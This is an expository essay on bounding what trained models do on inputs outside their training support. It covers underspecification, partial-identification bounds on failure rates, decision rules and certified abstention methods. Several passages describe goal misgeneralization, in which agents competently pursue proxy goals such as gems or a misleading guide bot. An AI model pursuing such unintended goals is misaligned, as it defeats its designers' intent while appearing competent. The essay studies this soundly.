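# Bounding what a trained model will do outside its training support

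## Why a good fit to training data leaves other behaviour open

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and returns an output, such as a label, a move in a game or a paragraph of text. A training procedure, not a programmer, finds this function by searching a large family of candidates for one that does well on a set of examples. Usually many candidates do equally well on the examples but give different outputs on inputs the examples did not cover. An analyst can handle this ambiguity with partial identification, which means reporting the full range of answers that the evidence and stated assumptions allow, however wide.

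Training examples come from a training distribution, which assigns each possible input a probability. The training support is the set of inputs whose probability is above zero (for inputs that vary continuously, the set of points whose every neighbourhood has probability above zero). An input outside that set is off-support. Developers usually check a model with a held-out test, which scores the finished model on examples kept out of training. Deployment is the use of the model afterwards, on whatever inputs users or the world supply. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a held-out test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. Deployment inputs often come from a different distribution, which that contract does not cover.

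### Four rules that fit the same data

Suppose each input is an object that is either red or blue and either round or square. In training, every red object is round and has the label 1, and every blue object is square and has the label 0. There are four possible objects and two possible labels for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 Boolean rules. The training data determine the labels of two objects and leave the other two open, so 2² = 4 of these rules fit the data.

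| Rule (answer 1 if the object is...) | Red round | Blue square | Red square | Blue round | Right in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Shape: round | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| AND: both red and round | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| OR: red or round, or both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

These functions are indistinguishable because they do equally well on the training distribution, whatever they do elsewhere. Each scores 100% on a held-out test, and testing them on another million matched objects would not reveal a difference between them.

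The last column assumes that the designer wanted the colour rule and that 20% of deployment objects are mismatched, half of them red squares and half blue round objects. The shape rule is then wrong on both kinds, while AND is wrong only on the red squares and OR only on the blue round objects. Someone who knows only that the model fits the training data perfectly and that 20% of deployment inputs will be mismatched can still say that it will be right at least 80% of the time. This is a simple no-assumption bound, since it holds whatever the model does on the inputs that training left out.

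In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each separate the two classes. The network learned location, and when location no longer matched the class, it did no better than random guessing. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because its design treats all parts of an image alike. A training procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one function over others that fit the training data equally well.

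### Three things one might not know

People who ask what a model "will do" outside its training data may mean any of three questions, and evidence about one is often little help in answering the others.

A good fit to the training data leaves open which function a future training run will return. That depends on inductive bias and partly on chance, such as the random numbers that set the network's initial weights. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of an image classifier that differed only in this random seed, and all reached nearly the same accuracy. They then showed each network a picture of an object and recorded whether it grouped the object with one of the same shape or one of the same colour. On average the networks chose the shape match 62.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between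 seeds, and the differences did not track accuracy. The preference for shape also depends on the training data. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. Colour was easier than shape to read from these networks' internal activity, and some layers carried less information about shape than they had before training.

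A finished model's weights are fixed, so anyone with access to the model can compute its output (or output probabilities, if it picks outputs at random) on any given input, including one that nobody has yet supplied. In the colour-and-shape case, two queries, one red square and one blue round object, reveal the whole rule. But a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each black or white, can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, which is more than 10¹²⁰ and too many to check. It remains unknown which inputs will arrive, and whether anyone will have checked them, or relevantly similar ones, beforehand.

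Computing the output does not settle whether it is correct or good. If the designer had wanted the shape rule, the same colour rule would be right on 80% of deployment objects instead of 100%, and the training labels are equally compatible with either intention. Geirhos and colleagues put the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder". A maze experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolates this difficulty almost completely. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this a failure only if the agent was supposed to collect lines and not gems.

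### Off-support is different from rare

An input that turns up once in a million draws is within the support. A training set of a million examples has about a 63% chance of containing it, and a set of ten million almost certainly does. An input outside the support has no chance of appearing, however large the training set. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove that this difference affects what a learner can guarantee. They consider a finite set of candidate functions over a countably infinite set of inputs. If every input has a nonzero probability in training, then for any chosen error level, a single sample size is enough to bring the error below it with high probability, whichever candidate is the true one and whatever the deployment distribution. This guarantee can fail if the training distribution leaves some inputs out. For any set of at least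 three candidates, and any deployment distribution that can produce every input, they construct a training distribution under which, however many examples the learner gets, there is some true function for which its error stays above a fixed level at least half the time. Their training distribution can produce infinitely many different inputs, but the guarantee depends on whether it produces the ones on which the candidates disagree. For example, a model trained only on five-digit sums may have seen a vast number of them without getting any evidence about six-digit sums.

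*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) makes the corresponding distinction between kinds of change at deployment. Some changes only reweight a shared support, making familiar inputs more or less common, while others introduce inputs from outside it. If 1% of objects had been mismatched in training and 20% were mismatched at deployment, the change would be a reweighting, and enough training data would have ruled out three of the four rules.

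That last sentence assumes a training procedure that uses its data perfectly, but real ones stop when the result is good enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting reward. They compare the intended goal with a proxy goal, a different goal that yields about the same reward in training. In a share α of training situations, and a share β of deployment situations, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than an amount C of the intended reward. In all other situations, pursuing the proxy loses no intended reward. Total reward runs from 0 to 1, and training accepts any behaviour within ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, some behaviour that training accepts will pursue the proxy perfectly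 in deployment and fall more than βC short of the best achievable intended reward. In the colour-and-shape case, with one mismatched object in 10,000, the shape rule scores 99.99%. A procedure that accepts 99.9% may well return that rule, because mismatched objects this rare can do as little to rule it out as if they never appeared.

Sampling alone cannot establish that an input is off-support. *INSPECTRE* (2018) defines the support size of a distribution as the number of symbols with non-zero probability, which is hard to estimate when some symbols have negligible probability. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024) points out that an arbitrarily large part of the support may hold an arbitrarily small part of the probability. Without further assumptions, a sample therefore gives only a lower bound on support size. *Optimal Support Size Testing* (2026) improves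 that lower bound but gives no upper bound. To claim that an input is off-support, one has to know how the data were generated, for example by having written the program that produced the sums.

For images and text scraped from the web, nobody fully knows the training support, and it isn't clear where to draw its boundary. One geometric criterion counts an input as inside if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that above about 100 dimensions new samples almost never lie in the hull, so this criterion would put nearly every ordinary held-out photograph outside. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test samples do lie in the hull in a network's last hidden layer,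 the internal representation just before the output. Whether a photograph counts as inside therefore depends on how it is represented. Bonnasse-Gahot also argued that closeness to the training data is a better guide to accuracy than whether a sample lies in the hull.

Sorting images by kind is no safer a way to decide what lies outside the training data. Researchers long trained classifiers on photographs and used sketches and paintings as the unseen style. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million images, and found that at least 7.9% were such renditions, against at least 0.4% in the older ImageNet collection. At ordinary settings, their classifiers labelled another quarter of the web images ambiguous. They also trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on natural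 photographs only, and it did noticeably worse on renditions than its reputation suggested. The categories themselves are unsettled. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) raises the question of whether a "sketch" domain should include sketches quite unlike those in the test set. For models that handle images and language together, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, call the boundary "ill-defined" and add that the training data of most leading models is not public.

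With text, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gets round the problem by training a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then putting typos into the test stories. This separates test data from training data about as clearly as text allows, but it still relies on the expectation that GPT-4 made no typos.

### Underspecification and goal misgeneralization

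D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. A good fit alone does not show that a procedure is underspecified, because the term depends on which models the procedure can return. A procedure that returned the shape rule every time would not be underspecified, even though four rules fit its data.

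The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. The standard model has a transmission rate β (unrelated to the β above) and an average number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can only be used to estimate that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, their arbitrary starting guess for D determined the forecast.

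They separate this from a structural conflict, in which the model with the best held-out score has to be a bad one. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so ignoring it would have lowered accuracy, and a second training run would probably pick up the same defect. In the colour-and-shape case, by contrast, a model that follows the intended rule scores just as well on held-out data, but the training procedure doesn't favour that rule.

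Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one the designer wanted training to instil. It can happen even when the training reward is entirely right, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it separately from goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user supplies poorly represents the intended one. It differs from ordinary breakdown in that the model still acts competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one agent, which earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past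 every obstacle while its reward fell further and further below zero. Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralization, since the agent was still competent. Their definition requires that the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. By this they mean roughly that a little tuning would get it to do so, though they call this account of capability provisional. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

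Comparing retrained models may not reveal this failure at all. Langosco and colleagues' best-known agent runs past a coin that they had moved, and they found the same behaviour across several random seeds, so a developer who compared those runs would have seen the same result each time.

### Why theorems and experiments bound different sides

A theorem covers every function that satisfies its assumptions, including functions that no training run has ever produced, so it can bound the range of possible behaviour. In the example, only four rules fit the training data perfectly, so accuracy cannot drop below 80%. The bound is only as reliable as the assumptions, and outside the support it depends mostly on them. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) notes that, without an assumption about how the functions extrapolate, a second model may agree with the true one on everything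 observed but differ from it outside the support.

Repeating the training shows the minimum width of the range. If ten runs return the colour rule nine times and the AND rule once, then accuracies of 100% and 90% both occur, and no sound bound can exclude either. An eleventh run may still return the shape rule. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat retraining as a "conservative indicator" of how much a procedure leaves open. Some theorems also prove that a bad function exists among those that fit the training data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for proxy goals, but they state that their proof leaves out inductive bias. To find out whether training returns such behaviour, they had to train agents in small grid worlds, where the standard method did return it.

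## What the data alone can bound

Economists worked out how to bound an unobserved quantity while studying surveys with missing answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) gives an example from the economist Charles Manski. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and want to know what share will have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of them. Suppose they find 80% of the sample, and half of those people, or 40% of the sample, now have a home. Anywhere from none to all of the missing 20% may also have one, so the true share lies between 40% and 60%.

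A deployment forecast has the same gap, because tests drawn from the training distribution measure a model's failure rate only on inputs that distribution can produce.

### Bounding a failure rate

Let s be the share of deployment inputs that are off-support, r the model's failure rate on the other deployment inputs, and u its failure rate on the off-support ones. By the law of total probability, the overall failure rate is an average of r and u, weighted by how common each kind of input is:

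P(failure) = (1 − s)r + su

Testing can reveal r, and suppose for now that the developer knows s. The data give no information about u, but a rate cannot be below 0 or above 1. Setting u to each extreme gives

(1 − s)r ≤ P(failure) ≤ (1 − s)r + s

If 4% of inputs are off-support and the model fails on 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is at least 0.96 × 1% = 0.96% and at most 0.96% + 4% = 4.96%. The width of this interval always equals the share of inputs that are off-support, however well the model does on the support. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives this bound for the probability of any event when some outcomes are missing.

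The bound is sharp, meaning nobody can tighten it without more data or a further assumption. For example, a model that fails on 51% of off-support inputs has an overall failure rate of 3% (0.96% + 0.04 × 51% = 3%), and its results on the support are the same as before. Each other value in the interval, including both ends, results from some choice of u.

"Between 0% and 5%" would also be true, but not sharp. Molinari calls such a loose set an outer region, and shows that bounds on several quantities can each be sharp yet form an outer region when taken together. Suppose every failure is either a harmful answer or a needless refusal, never both. Off-support inputs could add 4 percentage points to either rate, but not to both at once.

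Harm is harder to bound than frequency. If an unobserved outcome can be arbitrarily bad, the data put no limit on average harm, a point Manski (2026) makes about outcomes in general in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Some quantiles of harm can still be bounded. By a formula that Molinari gives, tests covering 96% of uses can cap the 95th percentile of harm, but not the 99th, because the worst 1% of uses might all involve off-support inputs.

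These bounds assume that the failure rate measured on the support carries over to deployment. A held-out test measures the rate on the training distribution, but r is the rate on the on-support inputs that users send. Suppose the model fails on 10% of hard inputs and never on easy ones, and hard inputs make up a tenth of the training distribution. The test then measures a 1% failure rate. If half of the on-support inputs in deployment are hard, r is 5%, and the correct interval runs from 4.8% to 8.8%, which barely overlaps the interval computed from the 1% rate.

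Manski's survey researchers avoid this problem by sampling at random from the population they care about. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski 2025) describes a case closer to testing a model, in which an experiment covers a group that makes up a known fraction of the population. The results still bound the population average, since the population is a mixture of that group and the rest. A developer can meet the same condition by checking a random sample of on-support deployment inputs, or by measuring the failure rate for each kind of on-support input and weighting the rates by how often each kind appears in deployment.

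Anyone who wants a single number instead of an interval has to assume a value for u. Survey analysts often assume that answers are missing at random, which here would mean that u equals r and the overall rate is exactly 1%. Molinari points out that the data cannot refute this assumption. A developer who quotes a held-out score as a deployment forecast makes the same assumption, usually without saying so. In the colour-and-shape example, this assumption would predict 100% accuracy for the AND rule, but that rule gets half of the mismatched objects wrong.

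### Sampling error and identification

So far r has been a known number, but a real test has a finite sample, so its result could be partly luck. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, distinguishes identification, which concerns what one could learn from an infinitely large sample, from statistical inference, which deals with the error from having a finite one.

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate on such inputs is p, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

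(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. The table combines this limit with a 4% off-support share.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the support | Upper limit overall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4.96% |
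| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 4.0001% |

Ten thousand times as much testing lowers the overall limit by less than one percentage point, and no amount of testing will lower it below 4%. The tests also have to be independent draws, so a thousand rewordings of one question do not count as a thousand tests.

As Molinari says, an identification problem improves only with a different and better kind of data. If testers could draw 300 inputs at random from the off-support 4% and saw no failures, the off-support contribution would fall from 4 percentage points to about 0.04. This calculation requires a random draw from what users will send, so 300 strange inputs that the testers thought of would not support it.

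### Small tolerances and unknown shares

Suppose 4% of inputs are off-support and a developer can accept at most one failure in 1,000 uses. The data alone rule out the model that fails on 1% of on-support inputs, because even the lower end of its interval, 0.96%, is more than nine times the limit. The data alone can't show whether a model that never fails on the support is acceptable, because its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%, which is forty times the limit.

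To certify such a model without further assumptions, the developer has to show that s itself is below 0.1%. One way is to split the tolerance, allowing 0.05% for failures on the support and 0.05% for off-support inputs. That takes about 7,400 tests without a failure, and a random sample of about 7,400 deployment inputs with none off-support. (Each figure allows a 2.5% chance of error, so that the two together allow at most 5%. This replaces 3/n with about 3.7/n.)

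If a single failure would be a disaster, the number of uses also matters. If one input in 1,000 is off-support, there is a 63% chance of getting at least one such input in 1,000 independent uses. Even if the model never fails on the support, the chance of at least one failure in those uses could be anything from 0% to 63%.

Often nobody knows s. If a developer knows only that s is at most 10%, and r is 1%, the interval runs from 0.9% to 10.9%. If s could be anything, the interval runs from 0% to 100%, and the test results do not narrow the range of possible overall rates.

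A sample of deployment inputs can bound s only if someone can tell which of them are off-support. For a model trained on five-digit sums, counting digits is enough. For photographs and web text, nobody can draw the boundary of the support, but the developer can use a stricter criterion and count an input as covered only if it belongs to a group from which test inputs were drawn at random. Doubtful cases should count as uncovered, because leaving out some familiar inputs only makes the interval wider than necessary, while including unfamiliar ones can make it wrong.

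### Assumptions and credibility

Assumptions can narrow the interval, and one example is assuming that failure rates change only gradually as inputs become less familiar. But stronger assumptions make the conclusions that rest on them less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. This general principle holds because adding an assumption to a list never makes the whole list more likely to be true.

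Manski's 2026 paper applies this idea to the philosophy of science, where scholars say that evidence "underdetermines" a theory when it fits several equally well. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Scientists often deal with underdetermination by picking one theory, usually the simplest, and citing Occam's razor. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He also questions the need to pick one, since a decision maker can keep every theory that fits and look for an action that does tolerably well under all of them.

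This argument does not address whether training procedures favour simple functions. They may do so whether or not the world is simple, but establishing that inductive bias would take evidence from training runs. The bound on the failure rate does not depend on whether the bias exists or on which functions training might return, because the range from 0 to 1 covers them all.

Critics have long complained that bounds like these are too wide to use. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a related worst-case analysis for surveys that some people do not answer, but by 1977 Cochran had decided that the figures it gave were too large to be useful. Manski replies that when credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted. People who disagree about stronger assumptions can also all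 accept a range based on weak ones.

He is harsher about researchers' common practice of replacing the question they care about with one they can answer exactly. He compares them to the drunk who looks for his key under a lamppost because the light is better there. Offering a held-out score as a deployment forecast has the same fault, because the score precisely measures performance only on the training distribution.

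Manski's reply is convincing about what to report, but it doesn't make a range of 0% to 4% more helpful to someone who can tolerate only 0.1%. They can still use the range to diagnose the problem. All of its width comes from the off-support share, so further testing on the support wouldn't narrow it.

### Choosing when only a range is known

A developer may have to act before anyone can narrow the range. Suppose the alternative to the model is an existing process that fails on 4% of inputs, and the model's failure rate is between 0.96% and 4.96%. The model could be better or worse than the existing process. Manski discusses two rules for choosing between them without assigning probabilities to the model's possible failure rates.

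The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. The model might fail on 4.96% of inputs and the existing process fails on 4%, so maximin keeps the existing process.

An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best choice one could have made knowing the truth. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the developer uses the model and it is as bad as possible, the regret is 4.96 − 4 = 0.96 percentage points. If the developer keeps the existing process and the model would have been as good as possible, the regret is 4 − 0.96 = 3.04 points. The developer should therefore use the model under this rule.

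| Choice | Failure rate if the model is at its best | Failure rate if the model is at its worst | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 0.96% | 4.96% | 0.96 |
| Keep the existing process | 4% | 4% | 3.04 |
| Send a random 76% of inputs to the model | 1.69% | 4.73% | 0.73 |

The last row follows from a 2009 result by Manski. When a planner can divide cases between two options, the planner following minimax regret sends some to each, in proportions that make the two possible regrets equal. Under maximin, the planner still sends every case to the existing process.

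In an all-or-nothing choice, minimax regret favors the model whenever the existing process fails on more than 2.96% of inputs, the midpoint of the model's interval. Maximin favors the model only when the existing process fails on more than 4.96%. If the existing process failed on 2%, both rules would favor keeping it.

Both rules have weaknesses. Maximin ignores how much good the model might do, and will reject any model whose off-support share is larger than the failure rate of the process it would replace. Minimax regret takes the possibility that the model is perfect off-support as seriously as the possibility that it always fails there. Someone with good grounds for thinking one of these more likely could assign probabilities and choose the option with the best expected result, which Manski accepts where the probabilities are credible. He claims only that a choice made by any of these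 rules is "reasonable", not that it is optimal. The calculation also treats harm as proportional to the number of failures, so the 76% split would be little comfort if one failure could do irreversible damage. (Minimax regret can also serve as a training objective, which is how Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it.)

A random split wastes information if the developer can recognise the off-support inputs. If the developer sends only those inputs to the existing process, and we assume it fails on 4% of them too, the overall failure rate is 0.96% + 0.04 × 4% = 1.12%, which doesn't depend on the unknown rate u.

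### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A model that abstains, or refuses, passes an input to a person or another system instead of acting on it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of off-support inputs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The model then acts on off-support inputs in 0.4% of uses, so its failures cannot exceed 0.96% + 0.4% = 1.36% of all inputs. In exchange, it refuses about 5.5% of all inputs.

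Developers measure the 90% catch rate on unfamiliar inputs they have collected, but the detector may miss other unfamiliar inputs more often. Without an assumption about those inputs, the catch rate could be zero and the upper limit would go back to 4.96%. Detectors also have a poor record against deliberate attacks. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial inputs.

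Goldwasser and colleagues get round this by checking whether functions that fit the training data label an input differently, rather than whether the input looks unfamiliar. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q, which may differ from P in any way. They assume that the correct answer to each input stays the same between training and testing, and that the true function belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension d. This dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, which is 4 for the 16 rules over four coloured shapes.

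The Rejectron algorithm first picks a function h that fits the training data. It then looks for another function in the class that also fits the training data but disagrees with h on many of the test inputs. It refuses every input where the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such function disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. The true function fits the training data, so it is always a candidate, and the search would continue if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs still accepted.

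When all 16 rules are allowed in the colour-and-shape case and h is the colour rule, the search finds the shape rule, which disagrees with h on every mismatched object. Rejectron refuses those objects, which make up 20% of the deployment inputs. All four rules that fit the training data agree on the other 80%, so h makes no mistakes there.

In general, with n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the selective classifier wrongly answers at most 2ε* of inputs from Q and refuses at most ε* of inputs from P, where

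ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

With VC dimension d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, ε* is about 3.4%. The guarantee then allows wrong answers on up to 6.8% of test inputs. Error in ordinary learning shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, but here it shrinks with the square root of d/n, and for some classes provably no algorithm can do substantially better. With a million examples, the formula exceeds 100% once d passes about 8,600. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no guarantee for them.

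The limit on refusals applies to inputs from P, the training distribution. On Q, the refusal rate is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. In the colour-and-shape case that distance is 20%, which is also the share that Rejectron refuses. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the distance is 100% and the model may refuse every input from Q.

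Noise worsens the trade-off between errors and refusals. If the best function in the class is wrong on up to a fraction η of inputs in both training and testing, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on Q and its refusal rate on P are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also tested the idea on a handwriting classifier trained on eight lower-case letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns what to refuse without using the test inputs, refused 21% of ordinary lower-case letters. When half of the test letters were capitals, it refused 46% and its error rate was 0.8%. But when an attacker filled half of the test set with slightly altered copies of letters that a classifier had misclassified, SelectiveNet refused only 24% and its error rate was 77%. A simple version of their own approach, which learned to tell training inputs from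 test inputs, made few errors on the letters it accepted from either test set. It refused few ordinary lower-case letters, and most of its refusals were capitals or the attacker's copies. It could detect the copies because it learned from the test inputs, so it needed a batch of them in advance.

Refusals may also mostly affect certain groups of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data leave out part of the population, as with face classifiers trained mainly on light-skinned faces. They say it is better to collect more varied data, or in some cases not to use machine learning at all.

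### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron must repeatedly find the best-fitting function in a class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) look for faster algorithms by letting the learner reject a whole test set. Their learner must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability. If it accepts the test set, its error on that set is at most ε (soundness). If the test inputs come from the training distribution, it accepts (completeness). It may reject test inputs from any other distribution, even if the change is harmless.

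These algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, but assume nothing about the test inputs. One algorithm compares the averages of the input variables, and of products of a few variables at a time, between the training and test sets. If any of these differ noticeably, it rejects the test set. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels. This is sound for any function that lies between two simple polynomials that are close together, because the matching averages keep the gap between them small on the test set. Another algorithm narrows down the possible straight boundaries between two classes as far as the data allow, then checks that few test inputs fall where the remaining boundaries disagree.

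Certifying a test set can be much harder than learning. For some classes of function over d variables, known algorithms learn in time that grows roughly as 2^√d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with their guarantee needs time that grows as 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0. Testing whether two distributions are close is also impractical, because even in simple cases the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

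*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends these methods, giving the first efficient accept-or-reject algorithms for broad classes of regression problems, including some neural networks. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that when nothing is known about the training distribution, refusing single inputs and rejecting whole test sets are equally hard, up to a reasonable factor in computing time. It follows that even certifying a straight boundary is at least as hard as a learning problem that nobody had solved efficiently in decades of work. An efficient certificate therefore needs either an assumption about the training inputs or another kind of data. They also show that the second option works for straight boundaries if the learner can get labels for inputs of its choice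 before it sees the test set.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster ways to refuse single inputs for several classes of logical rules, again for well-behaved training distributions. Its guarantee weakens as the cap on refusals is lowered. If the learner may refuse at most a given fraction of training inputs, the part of the error limit that comes from imperfect training accuracy is divided by that fraction. Suppose the best function in the class is wrong on 0.1% of training inputs and never wrong in testing. The limit on wrong answers is then about 2% if refusals are capped at 10%, and about 20% if they are capped at 1%.

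These algorithms are for classifiers and regression models with a clear mathematical structure. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) tested refusal rules on image and language models and found that rules based on likelihood ratios consistently outperformed existing ones when the inputs changed. This result helps in choosing which rule to try, but it does not bound the error under untested changes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the guarantees to agents that learn by imitation and then act in environments that respond differently. The agent can stop partway through a task, though in some tasks stopping may itself cause harm.

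Refusal also doesn't help with familiar-looking inputs whose correct answer has changed. The guarantees include a term for this, λ, which is the smallest total of training error and test error that any single function in the class can achieve. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that no accept-or-reject learner can avoid an error of about this size in the worst case. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes a different term from the error limit, the best training error achievable in the class, but λ remains. In general, nobody can estimate λ without labels from the test distribution. For example, if the class contained only the colour and shape rules but the designer wanted the AND rule, λ would be 10% on the deployment objects, and no number of unlabelled objects would reveal it.

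## Assumptions that narrow the bounds

An analyst who wants a narrower range than the data alone allow has to assume something that links off-support inputs to tested ones. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves this for testing whether a system's failure rate stays within a set tolerance. If the off-support share of deployment inputs is larger than the tolerance, two systems can behave identically on the support even though one stays within the tolerance and the other fails on every off-support input. Both produce the same test data, so a test that wrongly flags the safe system 5% of the time will flag the unsafe one no more than 5% of the time.

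Training data can refute many of these assumptions, because an assumption that restricts behaviour everywhere also restricts it on the support. If no violation turns up there, the assumption remains untested off the support.

### Smoothness

A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Let p(x) be the model's failure rate on inputs of description x, such as questions of a certain length and difficulty. (On a single fixed input, a deterministic model simply passes or fails, so its failure rate would jump between 0 and 1.) With d as the measure of distance, the assumption is

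|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every x and x′

Suppose the failure rate at the nearest observed point is 0.02 and L is 0.05. At distance 4 from that point, the failure rate is at most 0.02 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.22. At distance 20 the limit is 1.02, which rules nothing out because no rate can exceed 1. A slightly more distant observed point sometimes gives a tighter limit. In the first case, for example, if the model never fails at another point 4.2 units away, the limit falls from 0.22 to 0.21.

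Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, extend this reasoning to an average over many points. They start with records of decisions made under one policy, and want to predict how well another policy would do. If the old policy never took a certain action in some situations, the records contain no outcomes for it there. To find the lowest average outcome that the new policy could have in those situations, they solve a linear program:

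minimise (1/n) Σ πₑ(Xᵢ)·tᵢ, summed over situations without data

subject to |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L·d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair, and tᵢ = μ̂(Xᵢ) in situations with data

Here n is the number of recorded situations, πₑ(Xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy takes the action in situation Xᵢ, tᵢ is a possible average outcome there, and μ̂ is a model of the average outcome fitted to the data. Linear programs usually need a numerical solver, but this one has a closed-form solution:

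tᵢ = the largest value of μ̂(Xⱼ) − L·d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over all situations j with data

The upper limit at Xᵢ is the smallest value of μ̂(Xⱼ) + L·d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over the situations Xⱼ that have data, as in the 0.22 calculation. This simple formula is enough because, by the triangle inequality, a limit that passes through an intermediate situation without data is never tighter than the direct limit. The computing time therefore grows as n² instead of n⁵ in the worst case. As the data grow, the result converges to the sharp bound, provided that μ̂ becomes accurate wherever there are data.

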